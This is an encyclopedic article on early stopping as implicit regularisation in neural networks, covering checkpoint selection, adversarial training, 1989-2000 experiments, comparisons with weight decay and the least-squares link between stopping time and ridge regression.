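# Early stopping as implicit regularisation in neural network training

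## What early stopping is and when it can help

Early stopping means using a copy of a neural network saved partway through training instead of the final one. The person training the network chooses the copy based on its performance on examples kept out of training. This can help because a network can keep improving on its training examples after it has started to get worse on new ones, a pattern researchers have known about since at least the late 1980s. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no change to the network or to the quantity that training minimises.

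### Training and overfitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Given an image, a classifier returns a probability for each class, and a loss function scores that answer against the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest as the weights $\theta$ change, and each update moves the weights a little way against it:

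$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. Most training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates this with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, so an epoch takes 20 updates.

Long training runs seldom hold the learning rate constant. A typical schedule starts with a high rate and lowers it later, either smoothly or in sudden cuts. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150. Such schedules complicate early stopping a little, because a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from epoch 90 of that run has been trained only at the initial high rate. A run planned to last 90 epochs would have included its own cuts and produced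 a different model.

Careful practitioners split the data into three parts: a training set for updating the model, a validation set for choosing among checkpoints and settings, and a test set used only to measure the chosen model. They keep the validation and test sets separate because the checkpoint with the lowest error out of a hundred is partly good and partly lucky on the examples used to choose it. A researcher who picks a checkpoint by its test error therefore reports an error that is somewhat too low.

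A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this difference the generalisation gap. A wide gap doesn't mean that early stopping would help, because stopping early can improve the model only if test error starts to rise. For example, a network may reach interpolation, where it fits every training example exactly, while its test error is 15% and still falling slowly, so every earlier checkpoint is worse.

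### Regularisation with and without a penalty

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. Explicit regularisation is a deliberate change to the loss, labels, data or weights. The standard example is weight decay, which replaces the loss $L(\theta)$ with $L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Another is data augmentation, which means training on shifted, cropped or otherwise altered copies of the examples. Implicit regularisation comes from how the training runs, with no added penalty. Rice and colleagues call early stopping "an old form of implicit regularization". The label is partly a convention, since someone deliberately stops the training, but the loss is unchanged.

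*Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, repeats a 1990s argument that a shorter run restrains a network by keeping its weights near their starting point. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, then $\tau$ updates at learning rate $\eta$ can move the weights at most $\eta\tau G$, so a short run can reach only nearby networks. Because networks usually start with small weights, this limit acts much like weight decay, and the similarity can be shown precisely for least-squares regression. For a deep network, the bound is loose and does not show which of the nearby networks training will find, or whether they are any good.

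The same chapter treats training time as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user picks rather than learns from the data. Most hyperparameters need a separate training run for each value tried, so trying ten values of $\lambda$ takes ten runs. But a single run covers every training time up to its length, so the search adds only periodic checks on the validation set and storage for one extra copy of the weights.

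### The procedure

In its usual form early stopping goes as follows.

1. Set aside part of the available training data as a validation set. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, suggests a split of two to one as an example.
2. Train on the remainder only.
3. After every epoch, or every few epochs, measure the error on the validation set.
4. Whenever that error is the lowest so far, save the weights over the previous saved copy.
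5. When the run ends, return the saved copy, and measure its error on the test set.

Step 5 doesn't specify what ends the run, and "early stopping" can refer to two different practices. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them formally. In post-hoc selection, the run continues for all $E$ planned epochs, and the user then keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In patience-based stopping, the run halts once the validation score has failed to improve for $T$ epochs in a row, where $T$ is called the patience, and the user keeps the best checkpoint up to that point. When $T = E$, the run never halts early, so the two procedures are the same.

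Halting a run early and selecting a checkpoint after the full run can return different models. Suppose that six successive checks give validation errors of 30, 22, 18, 19, 20 and 17%. With a patience of two checks, the run halts at the fifth and keeps the third checkpoint, at 18%. Post-hoc selection keeps the sixth, at 17%. Halting saves computation but risks missing a lower minimum later in training, and there is a separate literature on how long to wait when the validation curve is noisy. Below, "early stopping" means using the model from an earlier point in training, chosen on held-out data, whether or not the run was cut short.

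Halting a run and keeping its best checkpoint are also separate settings in software. `EarlyStopping`, a routine in the neural network library Keras, halts training when the validation loss stops improving, but by default it keeps the weights from the last epoch before the halt. In the example above, that is the fifth checkpoint, at 20%. To get the third, the user must turn on the `restore_best_weights` option.

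Another choice is what to do with the validation examples, which the first run did not train on. Prechelt notes that in a real application one would add them back and retrain from scratch on all the data for about as long as the first run suggested. That length could be measured in epochs or in updates. If 200 of 1,000 examples are held out, the batch size is 50, and the best checkpoint comes at epoch 30, the first run has made 480 updates by then. On all 1,000 examples, 480 updates take only 24 epochs, whereas 30 epochs take 600 updates. *Regularization for Deep Learning* reports no good way to choose between them. The chapter also describes an alternative: continuing from the saved weights on all the data until the loss on the former validation examples falls below the training loss at which the first run stopped. This avoids a second full run, but the loss may never fall that far.

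### What there is to gain

Two invented training runs illustrate when early stopping is worth using. The figures are test errors in per cent for networks trained on all the available data.

| Epoch | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 22 | 22 |
| 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 40 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 15 | 23 |
| 60 | 14 | 25 |

The best error is the lowest test error at any checkpoint, and the final error is the test error at the end of training. In run A both are 14%, so the last checkpoint is the best one, and no rule for choosing among checkpoints can beat keeping it. Halting at epoch 40 would save a third of the computation but raise the test error by two percentage points, which may or may not be worthwhile.

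In run B the best error is 18% and the final error 25%, so the most that early stopping could gain is seven points. The user will not get all seven. Suppose that holding out a validation set leaves less to learn from and raises every error in the column by one point. Suppose also that the validation set, being small, favours epoch 40 over epoch 30. The chosen model then has a test error of 21%, and the gain over training on everything to the end is four points:

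$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{(25 - 18)}_{\text{final} - \text{best}} - \underbrace{1}_{\text{held-out data}} - \underbrace{2}_{\text{imperfect selection}} = 4$$

If the same held-out data cost one point in run A, the user would lose that point and get nothing back.

Apicella and colleagues measure how far the chosen checkpoint falls short of the best one as a relative gap. They subtract its test score from the best test score anywhere in the full run, then divide by the best score. In run B with data held out, the best accuracy is 81% and the chosen checkpoint has 79%, a gap of about 2.5%. Because the comparison is with the full run, the gap for a halted run includes any improvement it missed by halting. The best test score and best error are both known only in hindsight. Best error is what a user would get with a perfect choice of checkpoint, and it is slightly optimistic even then.

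In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues analysed a network with $m$ weights and a very large number of examples, assuming that some setting of the weights reproduces the true process exactly. Even stopping at the ideal moment would then help very little, about as much as removing half a weight. If the stopping point has to be found from held-out data, the best fraction to hold out is only about $1/\sqrt{2m}$ of the examples, or 7% for 100 weights, and the result is still slightly worse than training on all the examples to the end. The analysis requires many times more examples than weights, so it does not settle whether early stopping helps when weights outnumber examples, as they often do in large modern networks.

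Whether early stopping helps therefore depends mostly on whether test error starts to rise again during training. As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning calls early stopping crucial when there is a lot of label noise, meaning training labels that are wrong or that the input cannot predict. Predicting which patients will die is one example. A network tends to fit the correct labels before the wrong ones, so stopping in between keeps the useful part of what it has learned. When the classes are cleanly separable, as with photographs of cats and dogs, the textbook says to expect little benefit.

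### Training against an attack

The rule of thumb concerns ordinary test error. Much of the recent interest in early stopping comes from a setting with a second kind of error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

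$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

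The set $S$ needs a size limit, since an attacker who could repaint the whole image could defeat any classifier. The most common limit, the $\ell_\infty$ limit, caps the change to each pixel value separately at some $\epsilon$. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value can then change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

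Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes three steps:

1. Start from a random perturbation $\delta$ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss: $\tilde\delta = \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$.
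3. Clip every entry of $\tilde\delta$ that has gone beyond $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ back to the limit, then return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is over.

If a pixel has a value of 120, with a limit of 8 and moves of 2, its value must stay between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient points upward twice, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which clipping brings back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used these settings with seven rounds when training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

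Each training update then attacks a batch of images and takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered versions. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies using the gradient at the worst perturbation to lower the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. With seven rounds of attack, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one, so stopping halfway through saves much more computation than it would in an ordinary run.

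An adversarially trained network has two test errors. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that it misclassifies, and robust error is the share that it misclassifies under a particular attack with a given limit on perturbation size. A stronger attack may find perturbations that PGD missed, so the measured robust error can understate the worst case. The worst-case error is never lower than clean error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

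Clean and robust error may reach their minimums at different epochs, so the validation check in step 3 of the stopping procedure has to use one or the other. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes adversarial training that stops based on clean validation accuracy, with a patience of seven epochs, and restores the best checkpoint. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a check that runs PGD on the validation images at every epoch and bases the stop on the result. The second approach takes more computation per check, but it tracks robust error, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. A clean check can miss robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises while robust training error keeps falling, if clean error is still improving.

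## The first neural network experiments, from 1989

Numerical analysts were stopping iterative calculations early before anyone trained neural networks that way. They wanted to recover an unknown signal $f$ from a measurement $g$ that blurs it, much like sharpening an out-of-focus photograph. If $K$ describes the blurring, the equation to solve is $Kf = g$. Such equations are often ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in $g$ can cause a huge error in the exact solution. In 1951 Louis Landweber proposed approaching the solution in small steps:

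$$f_k = f_{k-1} + \omega K^{*}(g - Kf_{k-1})$$

Here $K^{*}$ is the adjoint of $K$ (for a real matrix, its transpose) and $\omega$ is a small step size. The formula is gradient descent on the squared difference between $Kf$ and $g$, with $\omega$ as the learning rate. The first steps recover the parts of the signal that blurring weakens least. Later steps recover the fainter parts but also greatly magnify the measurement noise.

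Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, worked out how the iteration responds to each component of the signal and how to adjust the steps to shape that response. The number of steps then controls the amount of regularisation (*Regularization of Inverse Problems*, lecture notes, 2020). One standard rule, the discrepancy principle, stops the iteration once $Kf$ matches $g$ to within slightly more than the known measurement error. Someone training a speech recogniser usually doesn't have a known error level to use. According to Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, there was little theoretical justification before the 1990s for the intuition that stopping limits the effect of noise.

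*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces early stopping in machine learning back to a 1989 paper on the size of neural networks.

### A task built to overfit

Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (presented in 1989, published in 1990), asked how many weights a network can have for a given amount of data. Widrow, a pioneer of the field, had suggested ten training examples for every weight, which they call "Uncle Bernie's Rule". Morgan and Bourlard's largest network on artificial data had 40 weights for every example.

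They wanted a hard task with a known amount of noise. They drew 64 random points in a four-dimensional box and assigned them arbitrarily to 16 classes, four points to each. Then they made two copies of the points, one for training and one for testing, and shifted every point in each copy at random. A network therefore had to learn which class belonged to each region from the shifted points. The range of the shifts was half the range of the original points in the less noisy version and equal to it in the noisier one. Random guessing would classify about 6% of the points correctly.

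Each network had four inputs, 16 outputs and a single layer of hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. The number of hidden units ranged from 4 to 128, and the largest network had 2,560 weights. Training lasted 10,000 iterations, each a full pass through the 64 training points, with a test every 100 iterations. Morgan and Bourlard averaged the scores in blocks of ten to smooth them. The less noisy version gave these results, in per cent correct:

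| Hidden units | Test, 1,000 iterations | Test, 2,000 | Test, 5,000 | Test, 10,000 | Training, 5,000 | Training, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.1 | 25.6 | 32.2 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 31.1 | 34.5 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 29.4 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| 32 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 51.1 | 87.0 |
| 64 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 86.9 |
| 128 | 26.9 | 34.5 | 40.5 | 28.1 | 47.2 | 91.1 |

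Of the four times in the table, 5,000 iterations gave the best test accuracy for every network. At that point, the 128-unit network classified 40.5% of the test points and 47.2% of the training points correctly. Over the next 5,000 iterations, its training accuracy rose to 91.1%, while its test accuracy fell to 28.1%. By then it was mostly fitting the shifts in the training copy, which are unrelated to those in the test copy. Stopping at 5,000 iterations would have avoided the 12.4-percentage-point drop in test accuracy.

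The best network size also depends on training time. At 5,000 iterations the three largest networks are within 1.4 points of one another and ahead of all the smaller ones. At 10,000 the 128-unit network is fifth out of six, and anyone who saw only these final results would conclude that it was far too large for the data.

In the noisier version, stopping early helped less consistently. The 8-unit network's accuracy fell from 24.7% at 2,000 iterations to 21.4% by the end of training, but the 16-unit network did slightly better at 10,000 iterations than at 2,000. Morgan and Bourlard write that all the networks generalised better when relatively poorly trained, which is a little too strong. Stopping early also did not bring the largest networks level with the smallest. At 2,000 iterations, accuracy fell steadily with size, from 24.7% with 8 units to 17.7% with 128. In a third version, Morgan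 and Bourlard spread the data points over four separate boxes and kept the heavier noise. The networks they tried, with 32 to 128 units, were within 2.8 percentage points of one another at 2,000 iterations, but the best and worst were 9.4 percentage points apart at 10,000.

Morgan and Bourlard put the standard deviation of a smoothed score at roughly one point and treat differences of three points as highly significant. This probably overstates the significance, because successive scores of one network on the same 64 points are not independent. The 4-unit network's test accuracy falls by 5.3 points while its training accuracy barely changes, so a change of that size may have little to do with overfitting. Oddly, training accuracy at 1,000 iterations is only about half of test accuracy, and Morgan and Bourlard don't explain why. The fall of the 128-unit network is harder to attribute to chance,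 partly because, from 8 units upwards, each larger network loses more between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations than the next smaller one.

### Steering a speech network

Before they ran these simulations, Morgan and Bourlard had begun to stop training early because their work on speech recognition seemed to require it. In that project, a network received nine successive frames (short slices) of recorded German and had to identify which of 50 phonemes, or basic speech sounds, the speaker was making. One speaker supplied 100 sentences for training and 100 for testing, which yielded 26,767 training patterns and 26,702 test patterns.

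After each pass through the training set, they checked accuracy on the test sentences and lowered the learning rate if it had fallen. They trained first with an entropy-based loss and then with squared error, stopping each phase when it brought no further improvement on the test sentences.

Those sentences served as what is now called a validation set, so accuracy on them could overstate accuracy on new data. In a further experiment, Morgan and Bourlard split the data three ways and kept the third part entirely out of the training procedure. (They called the part that guided training "test" and the untouched part "validation", the reverse of current usage.) They found no significant difference in accuracy between these two parts. That is plausible, since chance affects measured accuracy much less with tens of thousands of patterns than with 64.

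| Hidden units | Held-out accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Weights per training pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 62.7 | 75.7 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 60.6 | 73.7 | 2.31 |
| 200 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 |

The best network had 20 hidden units, and one with ten times as many did only 3.1 points worse. Morgan and Bourlard concluded that watching held-out performance during training makes the choice of network size matter much less. The speech results alone cannot establish this, because they include no full training runs for comparison and because the speech networks had about 400 times as many training examples as the artificial task, which would itself reduce overfitting.

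The artificial task does provide the comparison, and it supports the conclusion only for networks that were too large. With stopping, a network lost little by being too large, at least when the noise was moderate. Stopping did not help networks that were too small. At 5,000 iterations the 4-unit network was still 8.6 points behind the best, and the 5-unit speech network was 8.5 points behind. Morgan and Bourlard remained warier of large networks than their results justified. They expected any network with many more weights than measurements to reach a lower peak score than a simpler one, yet in the less noisy task the two largest networks had the two highest scores.

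### Large networks pass through the stages of small ones

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles tested networks of up to 800 hidden units and about 100,000 weights on seven problems, including steering a vehicle from camera images and modelling a robot's sonar. They limited each problem to between 100 and 1,000 training examples so that overfitting could occur. With early stopping, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that confirming it took many runs. A network slightly too small generally performed worse than one far too large.

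Small networks also needed early stopping. On NETtalk, where the task is to predict how English text is pronounced, some small networks became considerably worse with long training. Limiting the number of units therefore does not remove the need to choose the right checkpoint.

To find out why size mattered so little, Caruana and colleagues compared what networks of different sizes had learned on NETtalk. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved each at the epoch when it did best on a large test set. Then they trained an 800-unit network and, after every epoch, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. This measure doesn't use the true answers, so two networks that make all the same mistakes count as identical.

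The 800-unit network came closest first to the saved 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit and 50-unit networks and so on, before moving away from them again. If a 50-unit network is the right size for a task, one can instead train the 800-unit network and stop when it behaves similarly. One doesn't need to know the right size beforehand, because validation error indicates when to stop.

The networks resembled each other fairly closely. The squared differences between them were about 200 to 400, while their squared error against the true answers was about 1,600. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the difference between two networks would have been about 3,200, the sum of their errors. Some overlap is unavoidable, because every network fails on pronunciations that its input does not determine. Caruana and colleagues also report this comparison for only one of their seven problems.

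They explain that a short run keeps the weights small. A network with small weights can represent only fairly simple functions, however many units it has, so training produces simple functions before complicated ones.

This ordering depends on the training algorithm. On a small curve-fitting problem, Caruana and colleagues compared gradient descent with conjugate gradient, a faster method that also takes account of the loss's curvature. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but overfitted significantly, even at the best network size. Gradient descent did not always need early stopping. In another example, it trained a network with 151 weights to completion on 21 noisy points without much overfitting. The protection against overfitting in an early-stopped run therefore comes partly from the path gradient descent takes, and only partly from stopping early.

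### Weight decay as the explicit rival

Weight penalties became popular in the same years. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (1991), credit weight decay to Hinton and le Cun in 1987 and note that statisticians already knew it as ridge regression.

The conference volume with Morgan and Bourlard's paper also contained an early test of a penalty against overtraining. In *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, Chauvin trained networks to sort sound recordings into nine phonemes, with 63 training patterns and 27 test patterns. Between 500 and 10,000 passes, test accuracy fell from about 93% to 74% with 5 hidden units, and from about 95% to 62% with 10. Chauvin then penalised both the weights and the hidden units' activity. Accuracy stayed at about 95% until the end, regardless of network size, so there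 was no peak at which to stop early. The test set was tiny, but the fall from 95% to 62% meant that the network misclassified about nine more of the 27 patterns.

The weight penalty in that experiment levelled off for large weights. Krogh and Hertz analysed the plain squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1992). Its gradient adds a term $-\lambda w_i$ to the update of each weight $w_i$. If nothing else acted on the weight, it would decay exponentially towards zero, which is why the method is called weight decay.

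Krogh and Hertz proved that weight decay helps a linear network in two ways, one of which is to remove combinations of weights that have no effect on the training error. Such combinations exist when there are fewer examples than weights. Any amount of decay eventually removes them. Plain gradient descent never changes them, so early stopping cannot remove them, although they stay small if the starting weights are small.

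Decay also reduces the fitting of noise in the training targets, and this benefit is much closer to what stopping provides. The best strength is

$$\lambda_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\overline{u^2}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\overline{u^2}$ is the average squared size of the true weights. Noisier targets therefore call for more decay, and noiseless ones for almost none.

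Krogh and Hertz then tried weight decay on NETtalk, using a network with about 8,400 weights and between 400 and 5,000 training words. They recorded the error after 300 epochs and the lowest error at any point in the run, which is the error that ideal early stopping would give. Decay lowered both the final and the lowest squared error, so it would have helped even with ideal early stopping. The improvement in the share of wrong phonemes was less pronounced.

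On some problems, no checkpoint was good. Weigend and colleagues tried to predict the next day's change in the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar. Without precautions against overfitting, their networks performed hopelessly on new data "almost before the training has started". They had more success with weight-elimination, a penalty that is about the same for every large weight and so favours networks with few large weights. The predictions then accounted for 2.5 to 4.0% of the variance in daily changes, which is small but significantly better than chance. They still needed held-out data, because they used cross-validation to set the training error at which the penalty began to dominate.

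Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann, in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, compared the two approaches more broadly. They called stopped training "a true innovation" because it treats every set of weights along the way as a candidate model, a claim that overlooks Landweber iteration. On five simulated tasks without noise, they ranked each method from 1 for the best downwards and averaged the ranks:

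| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Weight decay switched on once overtraining appears | 1.6 |
| Stopping, with a lower learning rate once overtraining appears | 3.0 |
| Stopping, with a constant learning rate | 3.8 |
| Same network, no precautions | 5.2 |
| Constant weight decay throughout | 5.8 |

Constant decay did poorly, roughly as Krogh and Hertz's formula would suggest for noiseless targets, though the formula strictly covers only linear networks and small errors. The winning method used the validation set to decide when to start penalising the weights instead of when to stop training. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and Finnoff and colleagues warn that performance varied strikingly from task to task.

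Caruana and colleagues also objected that weight decay treats overfitting as a global problem. A model can overfit where the true function is nearly flat while underfitting where it bends sharply, but weight decay applies the same penalty strength to both regions. They preferred early stopping because it lets gradient descent fit some regions more closely than others. However, they ran no experiments with weight decay, so they did not show that it does worse.

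For ordinary users, convenience probably mattered as much as accuracy. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet discussion group, lists speed among the advantages of early stopping and says that it leaves the user only one major decision, how much data to hold out. Weight decay needed at least three strengths for different groups of weights, and tuning them often took vast amounts of computation. Statisticians disliked early stopping because neither training nor validation used the whole sample. Sarle thought the rules of thumb for dividing the data were little more than folklore, and he rejected a 1995 version of Amari and colleagues' theory because it assumed that training approaches the best weights equally from all directions. Since validation error can rise and fall many times, he considered it safest to train to the end and then choose the weights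 with the lowest validation error, although this loses most of the speed advantage.

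## Why a stopped run resembles a penalised one: least-squares regression

Nobody has a formula for the weights of a deep network after a given number of updates, so early work compared stopping with weight decay by experiment. Linear regression can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that both methods shrink the same quantities by similar amounts. It also explains why test error falls and then rises.

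### One direction at a time

Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $p$ numerical features each. The matrix $X$ holds the features, one example per row, and the vector $y$ holds the targets. The model predicts $Xb$, where $b$ is a vector of $p$ coefficients that correspond to a network's weights. Training starts from $b = 0$ and lowers the loss

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2$$

by gradient descent. As the learning rate approaches zero, the sequence of updates approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow:

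$$\frac{db}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}X^\top (y - Xb)$$

This is Landweber's iteration with infinitely small steps. The time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so 1,000 updates at a rate of 0.01 give $t = 10$. If the rate changes, $t$ is the sum of the rates over all updates.

When features are correlated, the gradient for one coefficient depends on the others. Using the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ as axes removes this dependence. The matrix stretches each eigenvector by a factor $s$, its eigenvalue, without turning it. This factor is the mean square of the training inputs along that direction. Inputs vary a lot along strong directions, which have a large $s$, and little along weak ones, which have a small $s$. In photographs, overall brightness is typically a strong direction and fine texture a weak one.

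Let $\hat b$ be the coefficient along one of these directions in the full least-squares solution, which training would eventually reach. Along that direction, gradient flow reduces to $db/dt = s(\hat b - b)$, and its solution from zero is

$$b(t) = \left(1 - e^{-ts}\right)\hat b$$

By time $t$, the run has therefore recovered a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ of the full solution. It recovers strong directions quickly and weak ones slowly, and it never moves along a direction in which the training inputs do not vary.

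Ridge regression, which is weight decay applied to a linear model, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + L\lVert b\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $b = \frac{s}{s+L}\hat b$. Ridge also keeps most of the strong directions and little of the weak ones. The natural match between the two methods is $L = 1/t$, since a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty. With that match, both fractions depend only on the product $ts$:

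| $ts$ | Recovered by stopping at $t$ | Recovered by ridge with $L = 1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Stopping and penalising give nearly the same result in very weak and very strong directions. In the directions between, stopping recovers up to 20 percentage points more. Ali and colleagues point out that no rule for converting $t$ into $L$ would make the two agree in every direction.

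A penalty can reproduce the stopped run exactly if its strength varies with the direction. Ali and colleagues show that the required strength is

$$\frac{s}{e^{ts} - 1}$$

At $t = 100$, this penalty is 0.0095 for a direction with $s = 0.001$, close to the 0.01 that ridge applies to every direction. For a direction with $s = 1$, it is practically zero. A stopped run behaves much like ridge on weak directions but leaves strong ones almost unpenalised. There is also a version for ordinary gradient descent with a finite learning rate, so the match does not depend on infinitely small steps.

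### Why the error turns

So far nothing explains why anyone would want less than the full solution. The reason is noise. Suppose that the true coefficient along a direction is $\beta$ and that each target also includes random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The full solution $\hat b$ then scatters around $\beta$ with variance

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{ns}$$

This variance is large for weak directions because the training inputs hardly differ along them, so slight noise in the targets can produce a large estimated coefficient.

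If a method keeps a fraction $g$ of $\hat b$, its expected squared error in that direction is $(1-g)^2\beta^2 + g^2 v$. The first term is the squared bias, the error from not having learned all of the true coefficient. The second is the variance, the error from the noise that the model has fitted. For a run stopped at time $t$, the sum is

$$e^{-2ts}\beta^2 + \left(1 - e^{-ts}\right)^2 v$$

Bias falls throughout training while variance rises. Early on, bias falls faster, because the model has fitted almost no noise. Later there is little bias left to remove, and the growth in variance outweighs it. The sum is smallest when the fraction kept is $\beta^2/(\beta^2 + v)$, which happens at

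$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\beta^2}{v}\right)$$

This time is finite whenever there is noise. Ridge keeps the same ideal fraction when $L = \sigma^2/(n\beta^2)$. This is Krogh and Hertz's optimal weight decay, apart from the factor $n$, which comes from averaging the loss over examples. In a single direction, the two methods therefore perform equally well when each is tuned optimally. They differ only because the user has to choose one $t$ or one $L$ for all directions.

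An invented example has two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Both true coefficients are 1, the noise variance is 1 and there are 100 examples, so the variance $v$ is 0.01 in the strong direction and 1 in the weak one. The table gives the excess prediction error, which is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond the noise that no model could predict. Each direction's squared error is weighted by its eigenvalue $s$, assuming that new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs.

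| Model | Strong coefficient recovered | Weak coefficient recovered | Error from strong direction | Error from weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 0% | 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0100 | 1.0100 |
| $t = 4.6$ | 99% | 4.5% | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.0190 |
| $t = 20$ | 100% | 18% | 0.0100 | 0.0070 | 0.0170 |
| $t = 69$ | 100% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| $t = 200$ | 100% | 86% | 0.0100 | 0.0077 | 0.0177 |
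| Convergence | 100% | 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Ridge, $L = 0.01$ | 99% | 50% | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0149 |

Error in the strong direction is lowest at $t = 4.6$, and error in the weak one at $t = 69$. Almost all the improvement comes from learning the strong direction, and a model trained to convergence has much lower error than an untrained one. However, its error is a third higher than at the best stopping time. The whole difference comes from the weak direction, where the fully trained model does no better than one that ignores that direction.

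By the formula for $t^*$, quadrupling the noise variance lowers the weak direction's best time from 69 to 22, while having ten times as many examples raises it from 69 to 240. In both cases the strong direction's best time changes by only a few units, because it depends on the logarithm of a ratio that is already large.

With many directions, the error must fall until the earliest of their best times and rise after the latest. In between, it can rise and fall. Suppose the noise variance in the example is 100 and the weak coefficient is 20. The total error starts at 5.0, falls to 4.4 as the model learns the strong direction, and rises to 4.7 as it fits noise there. Slowly learning the weak direction then lowers the error to 1.8 at $t = 161$, before it ends at 2.0. A run with little patience would stop at the first dip and keep a model with more than twice the error of the best one. Sarle's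 warning that validation error can rise and fall several times therefore applies even to linear regression with two coefficients.

The late rise in error is certain only if the errors in different directions add up. When there are more features than examples, new inputs usually also vary along directions that the training inputs miss. Errors along those directions can partly cancel or reinforce the other errors, so the lowest error may come at convergence. This account covers only ordinary prediction error. Error under adversarial attack also depends on the size of the coefficients, as a later section shows.

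In practice the user knows neither $\beta$ nor $v$ and has to find the turning point from held-out data. To test this, Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, trained a linear model on 20 examples and then drew 1,000 different validation sets of 20 examples each. For 701 of them, validation error reached a minimum partway through the run. For 288 it rose from the start, so early stopping would have returned the untrained model, and for 11 it never rose. Dodier also showed that the most probable stopping point is approximately the same for small and large validation sets, and that it is the point with the lowest true error. With a small set, the chosen stopping points therefore vary widely but are not systematically early or late.

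### Which method has the lower error

In the two-direction example, ridge has a slightly lower error than stopping, 0.0149 compared with 0.0150. Ali and colleagues proved that, for any features and any true coefficients, the expected squared error of the coefficients at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $L = 1/t$.

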